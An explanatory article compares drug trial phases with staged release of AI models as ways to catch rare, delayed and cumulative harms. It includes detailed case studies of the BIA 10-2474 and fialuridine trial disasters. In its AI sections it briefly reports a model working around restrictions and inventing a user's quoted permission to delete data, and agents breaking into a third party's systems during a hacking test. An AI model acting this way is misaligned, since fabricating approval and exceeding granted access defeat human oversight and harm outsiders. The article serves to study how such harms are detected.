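# Staged human exposure for finding rare and delayed harms of AI systems

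## What staged exposure is meant to catch

Staged human exposure is a way to introduce a product before anyone fully knows its harms. The developer gives the product to a small group of people, monitors them, and widens the group only if no unacceptable harm appears. Drug developers have worked this way for decades under regulatory oversight. Companies that build large AI models now do something similar, called staged release. They limit who may use a new model, how many people may use it, or what they may use it for, and loosen the limits later.

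Drug and AI developers both run pre-release tests, which are any checks they make before people outside the company are exposed to the product. Drugs are tested on cells and animals, while AI models are tested mostly through automated tests and sessions with expert testers. If these tests caught every harm, staged exposure would only delay release. They miss some harms because of careless testing, but even a test that follows its plan exactly can miss a harm that is rare, is slow to appear, builds up with repetition, or happens only in people.

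### Four reasons a sound test misses a harm

If ten friends eat a new peanut sauce and none has a reaction, the cook has learned almost nothing about peanut allergy, since most groups of ten include nobody who has one. A rare harm is one that affects a small share of the people exposed. Even if the harm is severe, a cohort, the group of people exposed together at one stage, may contain no case of it. Exposing more people makes a case more likely to appear. For example, *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) credits the discovery of heart muscle inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination to a database that collects reports of side effects after vaccines are in use. The finding led to a warning and a changed dosing recommendation for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

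Delayed harms, which appear some time after exposure begins, pose a different problem. Sunburn is an example, since skin that looks fine on the beach can turn red in the evening, after the exposure is over. The time from first exposure to the first visible sign is the harm's latency. The follow-up is the period for which somebody watches the cohort, including time after exposure ends. If the follow-up is shorter than the latency, it will miss the harm however large the cohort is, just as inspecting a million bathers at noon would miss burns that appear in the evening.

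Cumulative harms build up over repeated exposure and don't result from a single exposure, so waiting longer after a single exposure won't reveal them. Typing all day for years injures some people's wrists, but a doctor who examined a typist every week for a year after one afternoon of typing would find no injury from it. To catch cumulative harms, a test has to repeat the exposure about as often as real users will.

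Staged exposure is also meant to catch harms specific to people. Goats eat poison ivy without trouble, but many people who brush against it get an itchy rash. A study on goats would miss this harm no matter how many goats it included or how long it ran. Similarly, some harms from AI occur in a person's beliefs, feelings or conduct, so they can't occur in a test without people. Before releasing its model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested how well a version without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model scored within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic nonetheless classed the result as inconclusive, partly because scores had apparently reached the test's ceiling and partly because the targets were simulated rather than human.

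These reasons can combine, as when a drug injures one patient in a thousand, and only after months of daily use. It matters which ones apply, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Giving a drug to thirty volunteers can quickly expose a reaction that nearly all humans have and no laboratory animal does, but it would very likely miss a harm that affects one person in a thousand.

### The drug sequence

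A new drug usually goes from the laboratory through three phases of trials in people, then into monitoring after approval. The figures below for the human phases come from *Step 3*, a guide by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Those for the laboratory stage come from MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*.

| Stage | Who receives the drug | Usual length | Main question |
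|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Cell cultures and animals | 2 to 6.5 years | What does the substance do in a living body, and how toxic is it? |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How much can people tolerate, and what are the immediate side effects? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does it seem to work, and what further side effects appear? |
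| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit patients, and do less common or slower harms appear? |
| After approval | Several thousand people in phase 4 trials, and everyone who takes the drug | Open-ended | What happens in ordinary use? |

Before a drug is tested in people, its developer sends the animal data and the plan for human studies to the FDA, which has 30 days to review them and can block the trial if volunteers would face unreasonable risk. Researchers then start from a dose based on the animal results and raise it to find out how much of the drug people can tolerate. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics*, an article on drug safety monitoring, describes the first human doses as very low, with volunteers under observation around the clock. The FDA estimates that about 70% of drugs pass from phase 1 to phase 2, a third of those go on to phase 3, and 25 to 30% of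 the drugs in phase 3 get past it. At those rates, six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases.

Each phase exposes more people than the last, but the totals are still small compared with the number who will eventually take a successful drug. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, counted the people who had received at least one dose of each of the 200 new medicines that the European Union approved through its central procedure between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 for standard medicines and 438 for medicines against rare diseases. These counts include people who took the drug only briefly, and for delayed and cumulative harms, the number who took it for a long time matters more. For drugs meant for long-term use, an international guideline recommends 1,000 to 1,500 people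 in total, of whom only 300 need to take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline gives no reason for choosing 300 and 100. Of the 84 long-term medicines in the sample, 49 had been taken for a year or more by fewer than 1,000 people.

Duijnhoven and colleagues think this is too few, and propose that 1,000 to 1,500 people should take such a drug long-term before approval. They concede that larger trials cost more and delay patients' access to the drug, and that even a much larger trial would miss some harms. For example, regulators restricted the diabetes drug rosiglitazone after a study linked it to heart attacks. A trial would have needed about 60,000 people to show that link reliably. The six medicines whose approval was later suspended or withdrawn had been tested in more people than the rest (a median of 2,161 against 1,694), but six is too few to support any conclusion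 about trial size.

Trial participants also differ from the eventual patients. Trials commonly leave out people who are pregnant, have other diseases or take several medicines at once, as *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* notes, and usually last no more than a year. That is shorter than the FDA's range for phase 3, and brief for a drug that someone may take for the rest of their life. According to *Adaption and Application of the Four Phase Trials to Traditional Chinese Medicines*, phase 3 trials are often too small and too short to find rare chronic harms, which can take years or decades to emerge.

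So the sequence continues after approval. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, and researchers compare people who took the drug with people who never did. FDA's *Step 5*, the guide's chapter on this period, states that complete information about a drug's safety is impossible at the time of approval. The US National Academies describe the discovery of new side effects after approval as part of a drug's normal history. The first three phases limit how many people are at risk while the least is known about the drug, and regulators do not treat them as proof of safety.

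### The AI sequence

AI developers have no common set of phases with standard sizes, but their published accounts follow a similar order. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for updates to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first runs automated tests with large sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and safety. Staff with long experience of the models then talk to the new version to get a feel for it. For the most capable models, OpenAI adds red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 model similarly went through internal evaluations, internal red teaming and outside adversarial testing before its general release.

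Next, the developer's own employees use the model for real work. Some companies now require the model to pass a test before this step too. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the model had to pass an evaluation of whether it stays within the limits people set for it, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Internal use turns up behaviour that scripted tests miss. When Anthropic monitored its internal traffic, it found Claude Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked. At that rate, a test of a thousand prompts would probably contain no such case. In one case, the model needed a user's approval to delete something and made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of test runs could characterise them well, and regards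 this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

In a limited release, people outside the company, other than hired or invited testers, use the model for their own purposes for the first time. The size and length of these releases vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on the model before it came out. At the US government's request, OpenAI released its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a small group of trusted partners first and planned to open it to everyone within weeks. 9to5Mac reported a general release date of July 9, 2026. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities more tightly. It told Fortune (2026)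 that it would watch how a small group used them and widen access once it was confident in the balance between defence and misuse.

A developer may also run an A/B test, randomly giving some users the new version and others the old one and comparing the results. The developer then releases the new version to all users and continues monitoring it.

The staged release of AI systems superficially resembles the phases of drug trials. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) matches each drug phase with a step for medical AI. Its phase 3 is a randomised trial of whether the system's advice changes patient outcomes or leads doctors to trust it too much. The sequence that OpenAI described in 2025 for general-purpose models has no such step. Its A/B tests recorded thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which measure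 whether people like a model. A limited release that gives the first users a head start of a few days also cannot reveal a harm that takes a month to appear.

### Where the comparison is loose

A drug's maker generally needs the FDA's approval to change its formulation, labelling or dose strength, so patients years later take the same drug that was tested in the trials. OpenAI, by contrast, made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Watching people use one version for two months would have taught the company a good deal about that version but less about the next. Park and colleagues see the same difficulty in medical AI, where a change in the data or software may require going back through several phases at once. Even an unchanged version can give different answers to the same question, as Weidinger and colleagues point out.

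Dose is a bigger problem. Drug researchers spend much of phase 1 working out the right amount, and every participant gets a measured quantity. With a chatbot, the user decides how long to talk and what about. One person asks for a recipe twice a month, and another spends three hours a night discussing a divorce. An average over both would give little information about the second. Weidinger and colleagues stress that developers deliberately leave these systems open-ended, and that long-running social interaction with them creates risks that can develop unexpectedly. The effect also depends on what the user understands, how far they trust the answer and what they then do, so no one can determine it from the model alone.

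A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, but an AI system can harm people who have never used it. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) acknowledges that the agents compromised a third party's systems, and Fortune reported that OpenAI did not learn of the break-in until a week later. Hugging Face was not in any cohort, and the damage came from a test rather than a release, so watching OpenAI's customers more closely would not have revealed it.

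AI developers have a large advantage over drug makers in how quickly they can withdraw a product. A swallowed pill can't be taken back, but when an update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI returned all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic to an earlier version in about 24 hours. Still, fast withdrawal only helps once somebody has noticed the harm, and by then a general release may have reached many millions of people. Can watching a small group for a limited time reveal rare, delayed, cumulative or specifically human harms before general release?

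## A drug that became toxic with repeated human doses: BIA 10-2474

In January 2016, a trial of BIA 10-2474, an experimental painkiller, killed one healthy volunteer and injured four others in Rennes, France. All five had taken 50 mg every day for five or six days. Earlier in the same trial, six volunteers had each taken a single 100 mg dose without serious harm. At these doses, the drug therefore became seriously harmful only when taken repeatedly. A cohort of six was large enough to reveal the harm because it affected five of them, but the trial detected it only after they had been hurt.

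Bial, a Portuguese company, developed BIA 10-2474 to block an enzyme called FAAH (fatty acid amide hydrolase). The enzyme breaks down anandamide, a substance made by the body that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Blocking FAAH makes anandamide build up, and Bial hoped this would relieve nerve pain. Companies had already developed about ten other drugs that block FAAH. None had reached the market, often because they did too little for patients, but they weren't known to have caused brain damage in people. Bial hired Biotrial, a firm that runs trials for drug makers, to give BIA 10-2474 to people for the first time.

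### The animal studies

After the accident, the French medicines agency ANSM convened a committee of independent experts, who closely reviewed the animal studies. According to ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), Bial had tested the drug on mice, rats, dogs and monkeys, an unusually wide range of species for a drug of this kind. Laboratories dosed the animals daily to find the highest dose that caused no observable harm. The table gives those doses in milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day.

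| Species | Four-week study | Three-month study |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 100 | 25 |
| Rats | 30 | 10 |
| Dogs | 50 | 20 |
| Monkeys | 100 | 75 |

In every species, the harmless dose was lower in the longer study. Such a drop can mean that harm builds up with repeated doses, but researchers can't predict from it which organ the drug would harm in people.

Larger doses did harm the animals. At 100 mg per kilogram, some monkeys had degenerating nerve fibres in the brainstem. Two mice and a rat on very high doses had damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Dogs had lung damage and trouble coordinating their movements, and the laboratory had to put two of them down. One monkey died after nine days at 75 mg per kilogram, a dose that others survived for 13 weeks. The committee still concluded that nothing in these studies should have kept the drug from human trials. The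 brain damage had affected only a few animals, all on the highest doses, and the kind seen in the mice and the rat is fairly common in studies like these.

Researchers convert animal doses into human ones with a formula that allows for differences in body size. Rats were the most sensitive species tested, and the highest dose that did not harm them corresponded to about 100 mg in a person. Bial made that the top dose of the trial and started at 0.25 mg, one four-hundredth of it.

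### From 0.25 mg to 50 mg

Between July and October 2015, Biotrial tested single doses of BIA 10-2474 in eight groups of eight volunteers, with six people in each group receiving the drug and two a placebo. Biotrial used dose escalation, raising the dose with each group, from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. Another 12 people took 40 mg to test the effect of food. In October, Biotrial also began giving other groups of eight, split the same way, one dose a day for ten days. Four of these groups completed the course, at daily doses of 2.5, 5, 10 and 20 mg.

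*Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of FAAH Inhibitor BIA 10-2474* (Rocha, Santos and colleagues, 2022), Bial's own account of the trial, reports no serious side effects in any of these groups. A few people had headaches, and two people on 10 mg had brief spells of blurred vision.

The 50 mg group started dosing on 6 January 2016. *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, by Bird, Bailey and colleagues, describes what followed. On 10 January, the fifth day, one man developed blurred vision, a severe headache, slurred speech and poor coordination, and by evening he was in hospital. At about eight the next morning, the other five took their sixth dose. The first man was in a coma by late morning and died on 17 January. Four of the other five developed neurological symptoms, and the fifth went into hospital as a precaution. Two of the four still had trouble with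 coordination and memory when they left hospital, and the other two had no apparent lasting effects. Brain scans of the worst affected volunteers showed damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain and to part of the brainstem.

### Why the animals were a poor guide to dose

The animal studies led Bial to overestimate how much of the drug people would need. In monkeys, 0.3 mg per kilogram was enough for the maximum effect on the enzyme FAAH. From this, ANSM's committee calculated that complete inhibition in people should take between 10 and 40 mg. In the Rennes volunteers, 0.25 mg blocked about half of the enzyme's activity and 5 mg nearly all of it. The committee described the gap between animals and people as roughly tenfold, although 10 to 40 mg is only two to eight times 5 mg.

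Volunteers in the last group were therefore taking about ten times the dose needed for the drug's full intended effect. The extra drug could block hardly any more FAAH, but it could attach to other proteins, and BIA 10-2474 was more likely to do so than competing drugs. In laboratory tests, it inhibited other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that inhibited FAAH. For PF-04457845, a similar drug from Pfizer, the ratio was about 14,000. FAAH belongs to a family of around 300 enzymes, and Bial had tested its drug on only three other members.

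Two further properties made a high daily dose risky. First, FAAH had not fully recovered 72 hours after a dose, when hardly any of the drug was left in the blood, so with daily dosing, volunteers took each new dose while the last one was still working. Second, FAAH inhibition rose steeply, from almost none to almost complete over a narrow range of drug concentrations. If toxicity rose just as steeply, that would help explain why volunteers tolerated 20 mg a day for ten days but not 50 mg a day for five.

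### What is still a hypothesis

The committee concluded that the total amount of drug taken over several days must have caused the injuries in the 50 mg group. It had also considered other explanations. A dosing error was very unlikely, and an infection did not fit the scans or explain why the two people on placebo stayed well. A genetic trait shared by the injured volunteers was also unlikely. About 38% of people carry both of two forms of FAAH, and the chance that five of six randomly chosen volunteers would do so is about 3%. For a less active form, which about 5% of people carry, the chance is about two in a million.

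The total doses fit this explanation. Volunteers in the 20 mg group took 200 mg over ten days. The 50 mg group reached 200 mg on the fourth day. No one in the trial had exceeded that amount until this group took its fifth dose, and the first man fell ill the same day.

How the drug caused the damage is much less certain. The committee favoured two explanations: surplus drug had blocked other enzymes in the brain, or a fragment of the drug's molecule had poisoned brain cells directly. It also thought the drug had probably accumulated in the brain. Blocking FAAH was unlikely to have caused the damage by itself, since 5 mg already blocked nearly all of it and volunteers took 20 mg a day for ten days without brain damage. *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that American and European regulators reached a similar view after nearly 18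 months of investigation. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without any comparable reaction.

Later laboratory work strengthened the case that surplus drug caused the injuries, but did not settle it. Van Esbroeck, Janssen and colleagues, in *Activity-based protein profiling reveals off-target proteins of the FAAH inhibitor BIA 10-2474* (2017), exposed human cells and tissue to the drug and identified the proteins it attached to. It inhibited several lipases (enzymes that process fats) that PF-04457845 did not. The drug therefore had unintended targets in human tissue, but the study did not show that blocking them caused the injuries. Rocha and colleagues think the known unintended targets are unlikely causes. The drug acts on some of them at roughly the doses that block FAAH, and volunteers tolerated those doses. It inhibits another, an enzyme whose inhibition is known to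 damage nerves, only at concentrations higher than any in the trial.

Rocha and colleagues also dispute that the drug accumulated. The committee had inferred that blood levels rose faster than the dose at the highest doses and were still climbing on the fifth and sixth days in some members of the 50 mg group. Bial's full data show levels rising in proportion to the dose. On the first day at 50 mg, the average peak was 667 nanograms per millilitre, compared with 1,772 after a single 100 mg dose. Repeated dosing raised levels less than twofold in the groups that completed ten days.

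This is good evidence that the 50 mg group did not have unusually high levels of the drug in their blood, but it doesn't rule out a cumulative effect. If a drug binds permanently to a protein that the body replaces slowly, each dose can disable more of the protein even after the previous dose has left the blood. Nobody has shown that this happened in Rennes, and Rocha and colleagues call such explanations speculative. They suggest investigating damage to blood vessels, because scans showed tiny bleeds in the brain. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* (Couttas, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) still describes the mechanism as conjecture.

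### Where the staging broke down

For its first six months, the trial seemed to be a good example of staged exposure. Biotrial started with a tiny dose, kept the groups small, and gave repeated doses only after volunteers had tolerated single ones. ANSM's committee found that the trial followed usual practice at the time. The trial's weaknesses mattered most at the end, when the doses were highest.

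The repeated dose doubled at each step up to 20 mg, then rose two and a half times in the last step, to 50 mg. The committee thought that steps should shrink as doses approach the range where harm is more likely. The trial protocol that ANSM had approved did not mention a 50 mg dose and left Bial and Biotrial to choose the repeated doses as results came in. Bird and colleagues point out that ANSM had approved the single and repeated doses together. If Bial had needed separate approval for the repeated doses, it would have had to show the regulator the single-dose results first.

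Biotrial also started the 50 mg course less than three weeks after the 20 mg course ended, before the laboratory had finished measuring drug levels in the 20 mg group. The most recent repeated-dose measurements therefore came from people on 10 mg. Rocha and colleagues reply that these measurements, together with those from the single doses, correctly predicted the levels at 50 mg, but they agree that future trials should wait for the previous group's results.

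The trial's stopping rules, the conditions set in advance for halting dose escalation, were loose. One required severe, drug-related reactions of the same kind in at least four people in a group. The others required clinically significant changes in laboratory results, vital signs or heart traces in six or more people. Only six people in each group took the drug, so all of them would have had to be affected to trigger one of these other rules.

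People at Bial and Biotrial, not an independent board, decided whether a symptom counted as a warning. They judged the blurred vision at 10 mg to be unrelated to the drug. After the accident, doctors re-examined the 84 people who had taken the drug in earlier groups and found one with damage to blood vessels in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that controls coordination. Nobody knows when the damage happened. According to a report in the newspaper *Le Figaro*, cited by Bird and colleagues, this person was one of the two who had had blurred vision. This is far from proof that the drug had already harmed someone at 10 mg. Although the drug acted on the brain, the protocol included no cognitive tests, which might have picked up subtler changes.

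Finally, everyone in the 50 mg group started on the same day. When the first man went into hospital, Biotrial did not at first suspect the drug, and gave the others their sixth dose without waiting for the results of his brain scan. Stopping that evening would not have saved him, and a second volunteer already had symptoms, but it might have spared the others some or all of their injuries.

### Sending one person ahead

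A 2006 trial in the United Kingdom had already shown the danger of dosing a whole group in quick succession. Researchers gave six healthy men TGN1412, an antibody that acts on the immune system, ten minutes apart. All six had a cytokine release storm, a massive and dangerous immune reaction. They survived, but by the time the first man's reaction was clear, the others had already received the drug. European guidance then recommended staggered dosing for high-risk drugs. One person, sometimes called a sentinel, takes the drug first, and the others wait until the researchers have seen how that person reacts.

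BIA 10-2474 did not count as high-risk, so the recommendation did not apply. Biotrial staggered dosing only at the lowest single dose, giving one person the drug and another a placebo 24 hours before dosing the rest. If safety concerns arose, the protocol allowed up to four people in each later group to start a day before the others.

Rocha and colleagues say that starting some volunteers a day later would not have helped at 50 mg, because the first symptoms took at least five days to appear. By the evening of the fifth day, the early starters would have taken five doses and the late starters four. The delay has to be longer than the reaction's latency, so one day is enough for a reaction like the one to TGN1412, which develops within hours.

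Michael Eddleston, a professor of clinical toxicology at the University of Edinburgh, argued in Outsourcing-Pharma's *BIA 10-2474* (2016) that one person should have completed all ten daily doses before anyone else in the group began. Then only that person would have received the toxic dose, and perhaps would not have died.

Suppose each of the six people would have reacted to the drug just as they did. If the man who died had gone first, he would probably still have died, but the four others who were injured would have been spared. If one of those four had gone first, there might have been one injury and no deaths, provided somebody recognised the symptoms. Two of the four had only mild symptoms, which doctors found hard to interpret. If the unaffected person had gone first, Biotrial would have seen nothing wrong and dosed the other five. One sentinel would therefore have improved the odds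 considerably without guaranteeing anyone's safety. With two sentinels, at least one would have fallen ill, since only one person in the group was unaffected.

A ten-day head start in each of the six planned repeated-dose groups would have added about two months to the trial. Eddleston, Cohen and Webb (2016), in *Implications of the BIA-102474-101 study for review of first-into-human clinical trials*, note that European researchers had run thousands of first-in-human trials over the previous decade with few severe reactions, so in most trials the extra wait would have prevented nothing. Still, two months is a modest delay for a drug that takes years to develop. Eddleston and colleagues recommend longer gaps particularly where researchers have reason to expect late reactions. Bial had no such expectation, so this recommendation might have changed nothing in Rennes. Even a ten-day wait would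 not expose a harm that takes months to appear, as the drug fialuridine's did.

### The revised European rules

The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline on first-in-human trials in 2017. The editorial *BIA 10-2474* (Peck, Holstein and van der Graaf, 2022), published in the same journal as Bial's results, highlights two changes. The highest dose should now be at most a small multiple of the dose that achieves the drug's full intended effect. Researchers must also stop raising the dose after a single serious reaction that the drug might have caused, whereas the Rennes protocol required four severe reactions.

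The dose limit is the more powerful of the two. If Bial had stopped at four times the fully effective dose, nobody would have taken more than 20 mg a day, which volunteers tolerated for ten days. Peck and colleagues believe that this limit would have prevented the death and all the serious injuries, and that the one-reaction rule could have prevented the other injuries but not the death. They warn that the limit might not protect people from the next drug of this kind. Nobody has commissioned a systematic search for the mechanism, so nobody knows what multiple would be safe for a drug that harms the brain in the same way.

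### Did the tests or their readers miss the danger?

Rocha and colleagues, who were all Bial employees at the time of the study or paid consultants to the company, argue that nobody could have foreseen the injuries. They say that there was no warning of serious harm in earlier groups, and that ANSM and the ethics committee had also judged the drug not to be high-risk.

They also point to other FAAH inhibitors, including PF-04457845, which researchers had given to volunteers at 133 times the dose needed for complete inhibition, with no sign of toxicity. By comparison, BIA 10-2474's top dose of about 20 times looked moderate. The comparison is weaker than it seems because PF-04457845 is much more selective, so a surplus of it has far fewer other enzymes to act on.

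Cohen, van Smeden and Webb (2021), in *De-risking Clinical Trials*, think that careful readers of the investigator's brochure would have seen reasons to stop sooner. The brochure is the summary of earlier results that a developer prepares for regulators and trial doctors. They sorted its findings by the peak level of the drug in the blood. For most drugs, findings sorted this way go from no effect to the intended effect, then mild side effects, then severe harm, but for BIA 10-2474, mild and severe findings alternated. Dogs became seriously ill at levels that caused only minor effects in rats and monkeys, and nerve damage appeared at widely varying doses. Severe harm in animals often came without milder symptoms first, so researchers could not count on mild symptoms to warn them in people.

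In 2016, two of these critics, Cohen and Webb, joined Eddleston in accepting that the trial had not seemed high-risk, provided that no unreported warning signs came to light. They changed their assessment after reading the brochure. Bial refused to let them publish the brochure and threatened legal action, so other researchers cannot easily check their interpretation.

ANSM's committee also read the brochure and found no such warning. It cautioned that very high doses injure most animals in some way, so anyone who searches the results after an accident will probably find an injury that resembles it. Cohen and colleagues tried to avoid hindsight by using only what Bial knew beforehand, but they already knew how the trial had ended. The apparent safety margin was also wide. Blood levels at 50 mg peaked at around 600 nanograms per millilitre, while the harmless doses in animals produced peaks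 of 5,000 to 50,000.

The committee did criticise the quality of the brochure, which contained mistranslations and incorrect figures. One chart left out the result for gabapentin, an existing drug that had relieved pain in mice far better than BIA 10-2474.

The animal results gave grounds for caution, but nobody could have predicted from them that 50 mg a day would damage human brains. The volunteers' responses to the drug were a better reason to stop. In Bial's published data, raising the single dose fortyfold, from 2.5 to 100 mg, increased peak anandamide levels by only about half, so the drug was already close to its full effect at the low end of the range. Rocha and colleagues explain that technical problems prevented the laboratory from measuring FAAH activity reliably during the trial. Cohen and colleagues reply that Biotrial should have paused until the laboratory solved these problems.

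## A drug whose toxicity appeared after months: fialuridine

In June 1993, doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped a trial of fialuridine, an experimental drug against hepatitis B, after one of its 15 patients went into hospital with a failing liver. Six more patients then developed liver failure. Five of the seven died, and the other two survived after liver transplants. All seven had taken fialuridine for at least nine weeks, whereas BIA 10-2474 injured volunteers within a week. Earlier groups had taken fialuridine for two to four weeks with few side effects.

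Hepatitis B is a viral liver infection that can lead to scarring and cancer when it becomes chronic. In the early 1990s, the only approved treatment was interferon, which patients had to inject. It suppressed the virus in about a third of them and often had unpleasant side effects. Fialuridine could be swallowed, and it suppressed the virus better than any similar drug tried before.

### Four cohorts in four years

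The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), which the US government commissioned after the deaths, reconstructs the whole series of trials. The first trial tested fiacitabine, a related drug that the body quickly converts into fialuridine.

| Trial | Patients | Treatment | Follow-up | What doctors saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989–90 (fiacitabine) | 12 with HIV and another virus, cytomegalovirus | Planned limit of 4 weeks | 3 months in total | Nausea and fatigue; four patients later died, one of them of liver failure |
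| 1990–92 | 43 with HIV, 30 of whom also had hepatitis B | 2 weeks, with a second course for four patients | 4 weeks after treatment | Steep falls in hepatitis B virus; three of the four who had a second course died within six months of it |
| 1992 | 24 with hepatitis B but not HIV | 4 weeks | 6 months | Mild side effects; one patient died four months after treatment |
| 1993 | 15 with hepatitis B, 11 of them from the 1992 trial | Planned for 6 months, stopped after 3 | Survivors still under observation in 1995 | Seven cases of liver failure and five deaths |

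The early courses were short because researchers had little data from animals given the drug for long periods. The virus came back in most patients after these courses, so the doctors wanted to treat for longer, and they lowered the daily dose to compensate. Patients in the 1993 trial took 0.1 or 0.25 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, compared with the 1 mg per kilogram that many patients had taken in the two-week trial. The 1993 trial looked cautious by daily dose, but its planned treatment was six times as long as any before it.

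The first ten patients started taking fialuridine between late March and 21 April 1993. Enrolment was quick because the NIH doctors already knew the patients from the 1992 trial. For about eight weeks, they had only mild side effects. In early June, nausea, vomiting and cramps became more common, and by the middle of the month three patients were no longer taking the drug. The virus had become undetectable in six of the ten patients by 22 June, when the doctors met the trial's sponsor, the drug company Eli Lilly, and decided to carry on for another week.

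Three days later, a 42-year-old man who had stopped taking fialuridine 17 days earlier arrived at an emergency room in shock, with a failing liver and a dangerous build-up of acid in his blood. The NIH team halted the trial the next day.

### Why stopping the drug did not stop the harm

Several patients became much sicker after they stopped taking the drug. A 52-year-old man whom the Institute of Medicine calls patient 4 had no new complaints when doctors examined him on 26 June, and his liver was working well. He stopped the drug that day. Over the next two weeks his liver failed, and he died on 16 July while waiting for a transplant.

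The likely explanation is damage to the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. Mitochondria have their own DNA, which the cell has to keep copying. Fialuridine resembles thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA, so it can disrupt the copying of the virus, but human cells can also build it into their own DNA. According to *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery*, the activated drug inhibits polymerase gamma, the enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA. This leaves the cell with less mitochondrial DNA and with misshapen mitochondria.

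Cells without enough working mitochondria make energy in a way that releases lactic acid, and they burn fat poorly. This matches the lactic acid that doctors found in the patients' blood, and the fat droplets and swollen mitochondria that filled their liver cells.

It also fits the delay, because a cell can probably live for some time on the mitochondria it already has, so early damage causes few symptoms. *TGN1412*, a review of the 2006 trial disaster in the United Kingdom, cites evidence that fialuridine accumulates in the DNA of the liver and other tissues during long treatment. When a patient stops taking the drug, the fialuridine already built into the DNA stays there. The drug also stayed in the blood longer than expected. Early measurements suggested a half-life of one to four hours, but a more sensitive test, ready only in June 1993, put it at about 29 hours.

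### Why the earlier trials raised no clear alarm

The two-week trial followed patients for only four weeks after treatment. One man died of liver disease four months after his second course. The Institute of Medicine reports that the investigators did not learn of his death until July 1993, when patients in the last trial were already dying.

Even when doctors knew about a death, they could plausibly blame something other than fialuridine. Everyone in the first two trials had HIV, and many also had damaged livers. One man died of pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas, about two months after his second course. He had recently started taking didanosine, an HIV drug known to cause pancreatitis, and his doctors attributed his death to it.

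The usual test for liver damage was also ambiguous. Dying liver cells release enzymes into the blood, so a rise in these enzymes normally means harm. In hepatitis B, a temporary rise, called a flare, can also mean that treatment is working, because the immune system clears the virus by destroying infected cells. In the 1992 trial, the virus became undetectable in nine patients, and eight of them had flares. When the NIH doctors, Lilly and the FDA planned the 1993 trial, they set no rule for reducing the dose when enzymes rose, because they feared taking patients off a drug that was curing them.

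A stopping rule based on liver enzymes would probably not have saved the seven patients. Their ALT, one of those enzymes, rose less than twofold on average. Bilirubin, a yellow pigment that a failing liver cannot clear, eventually rose more than tenfold, but in at least four of the seven it stayed normal the whole time they were taking the drug.

### Patient 4D

The death in the 1992 trial came closest to a warning. The patient, listed as 4D in the records, was a 59-year-old man who took the trial's highest dose for 28 days and finished on 2 September. At his check-up later that month he had no symptoms. In October, about two months after his first dose, he developed fatigue, nausea and pain in the upper abdomen. His liver enzymes were two to four times their earlier level and he had little virus in his blood, so the NIH doctors thought he was having a hepatitis flare. His feet were also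 numb, a sign of nerve damage.

In November he had his gallbladder removed against the NIH doctors' advice. The surgeon found no gallstones. Within about a week, fluid was collecting in his abdomen. By late December he had lactic acid in his blood and signs of pancreatitis, and he was increasingly confused, although his liver enzymes were nearly normal. He died in early January 1993, and the autopsy found large amounts of fat in his liver cells.

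The investigators attributed his death to complications of the operation, possibly involving the anaesthetic. He had stopped taking fialuridine two months before the operation, and his decline came straight after it. A liver sample taken during surgery also contained about as little fat as one from before treatment, so the fatty change had happened since the operation. That would nearly rule out a drug that acts quickly, but with fialuridine the liver could still look much the same two months after treatment and fail two months later.

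The Institute of Medicine now counts 4D's death as the first unequivocally caused by fialuridine. It does not blame the investigators for missing this, because nobody had yet described the drug's toxicity, but it thinks "cause unknown" would have been more accurate than attributing the death to surgery. The investigators discussed the case with pathologists, the ethics board and the FDA. They also told every patient in the 1993 trial that the drug might have caused the death, but the written consent form did not mention this.

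Their earlier puzzlement over 4D helped them recognise the same combination of symptoms when the 42-year-old man reached the emergency room, and they stopped the trial within 12 hours. By then, all ten of the early starters had taken the drug for nearly two months or longer.

Like 4D, another man in the 1992 trial had symptoms that doctors attributed to something other than fialuridine. He developed numbness in late September, more than four months after his last dose. Doctors suspected his earlier heavy drinking, which had caused similar symptoms five years before. The Institute of Medicine thinks fialuridine was the likely cause.

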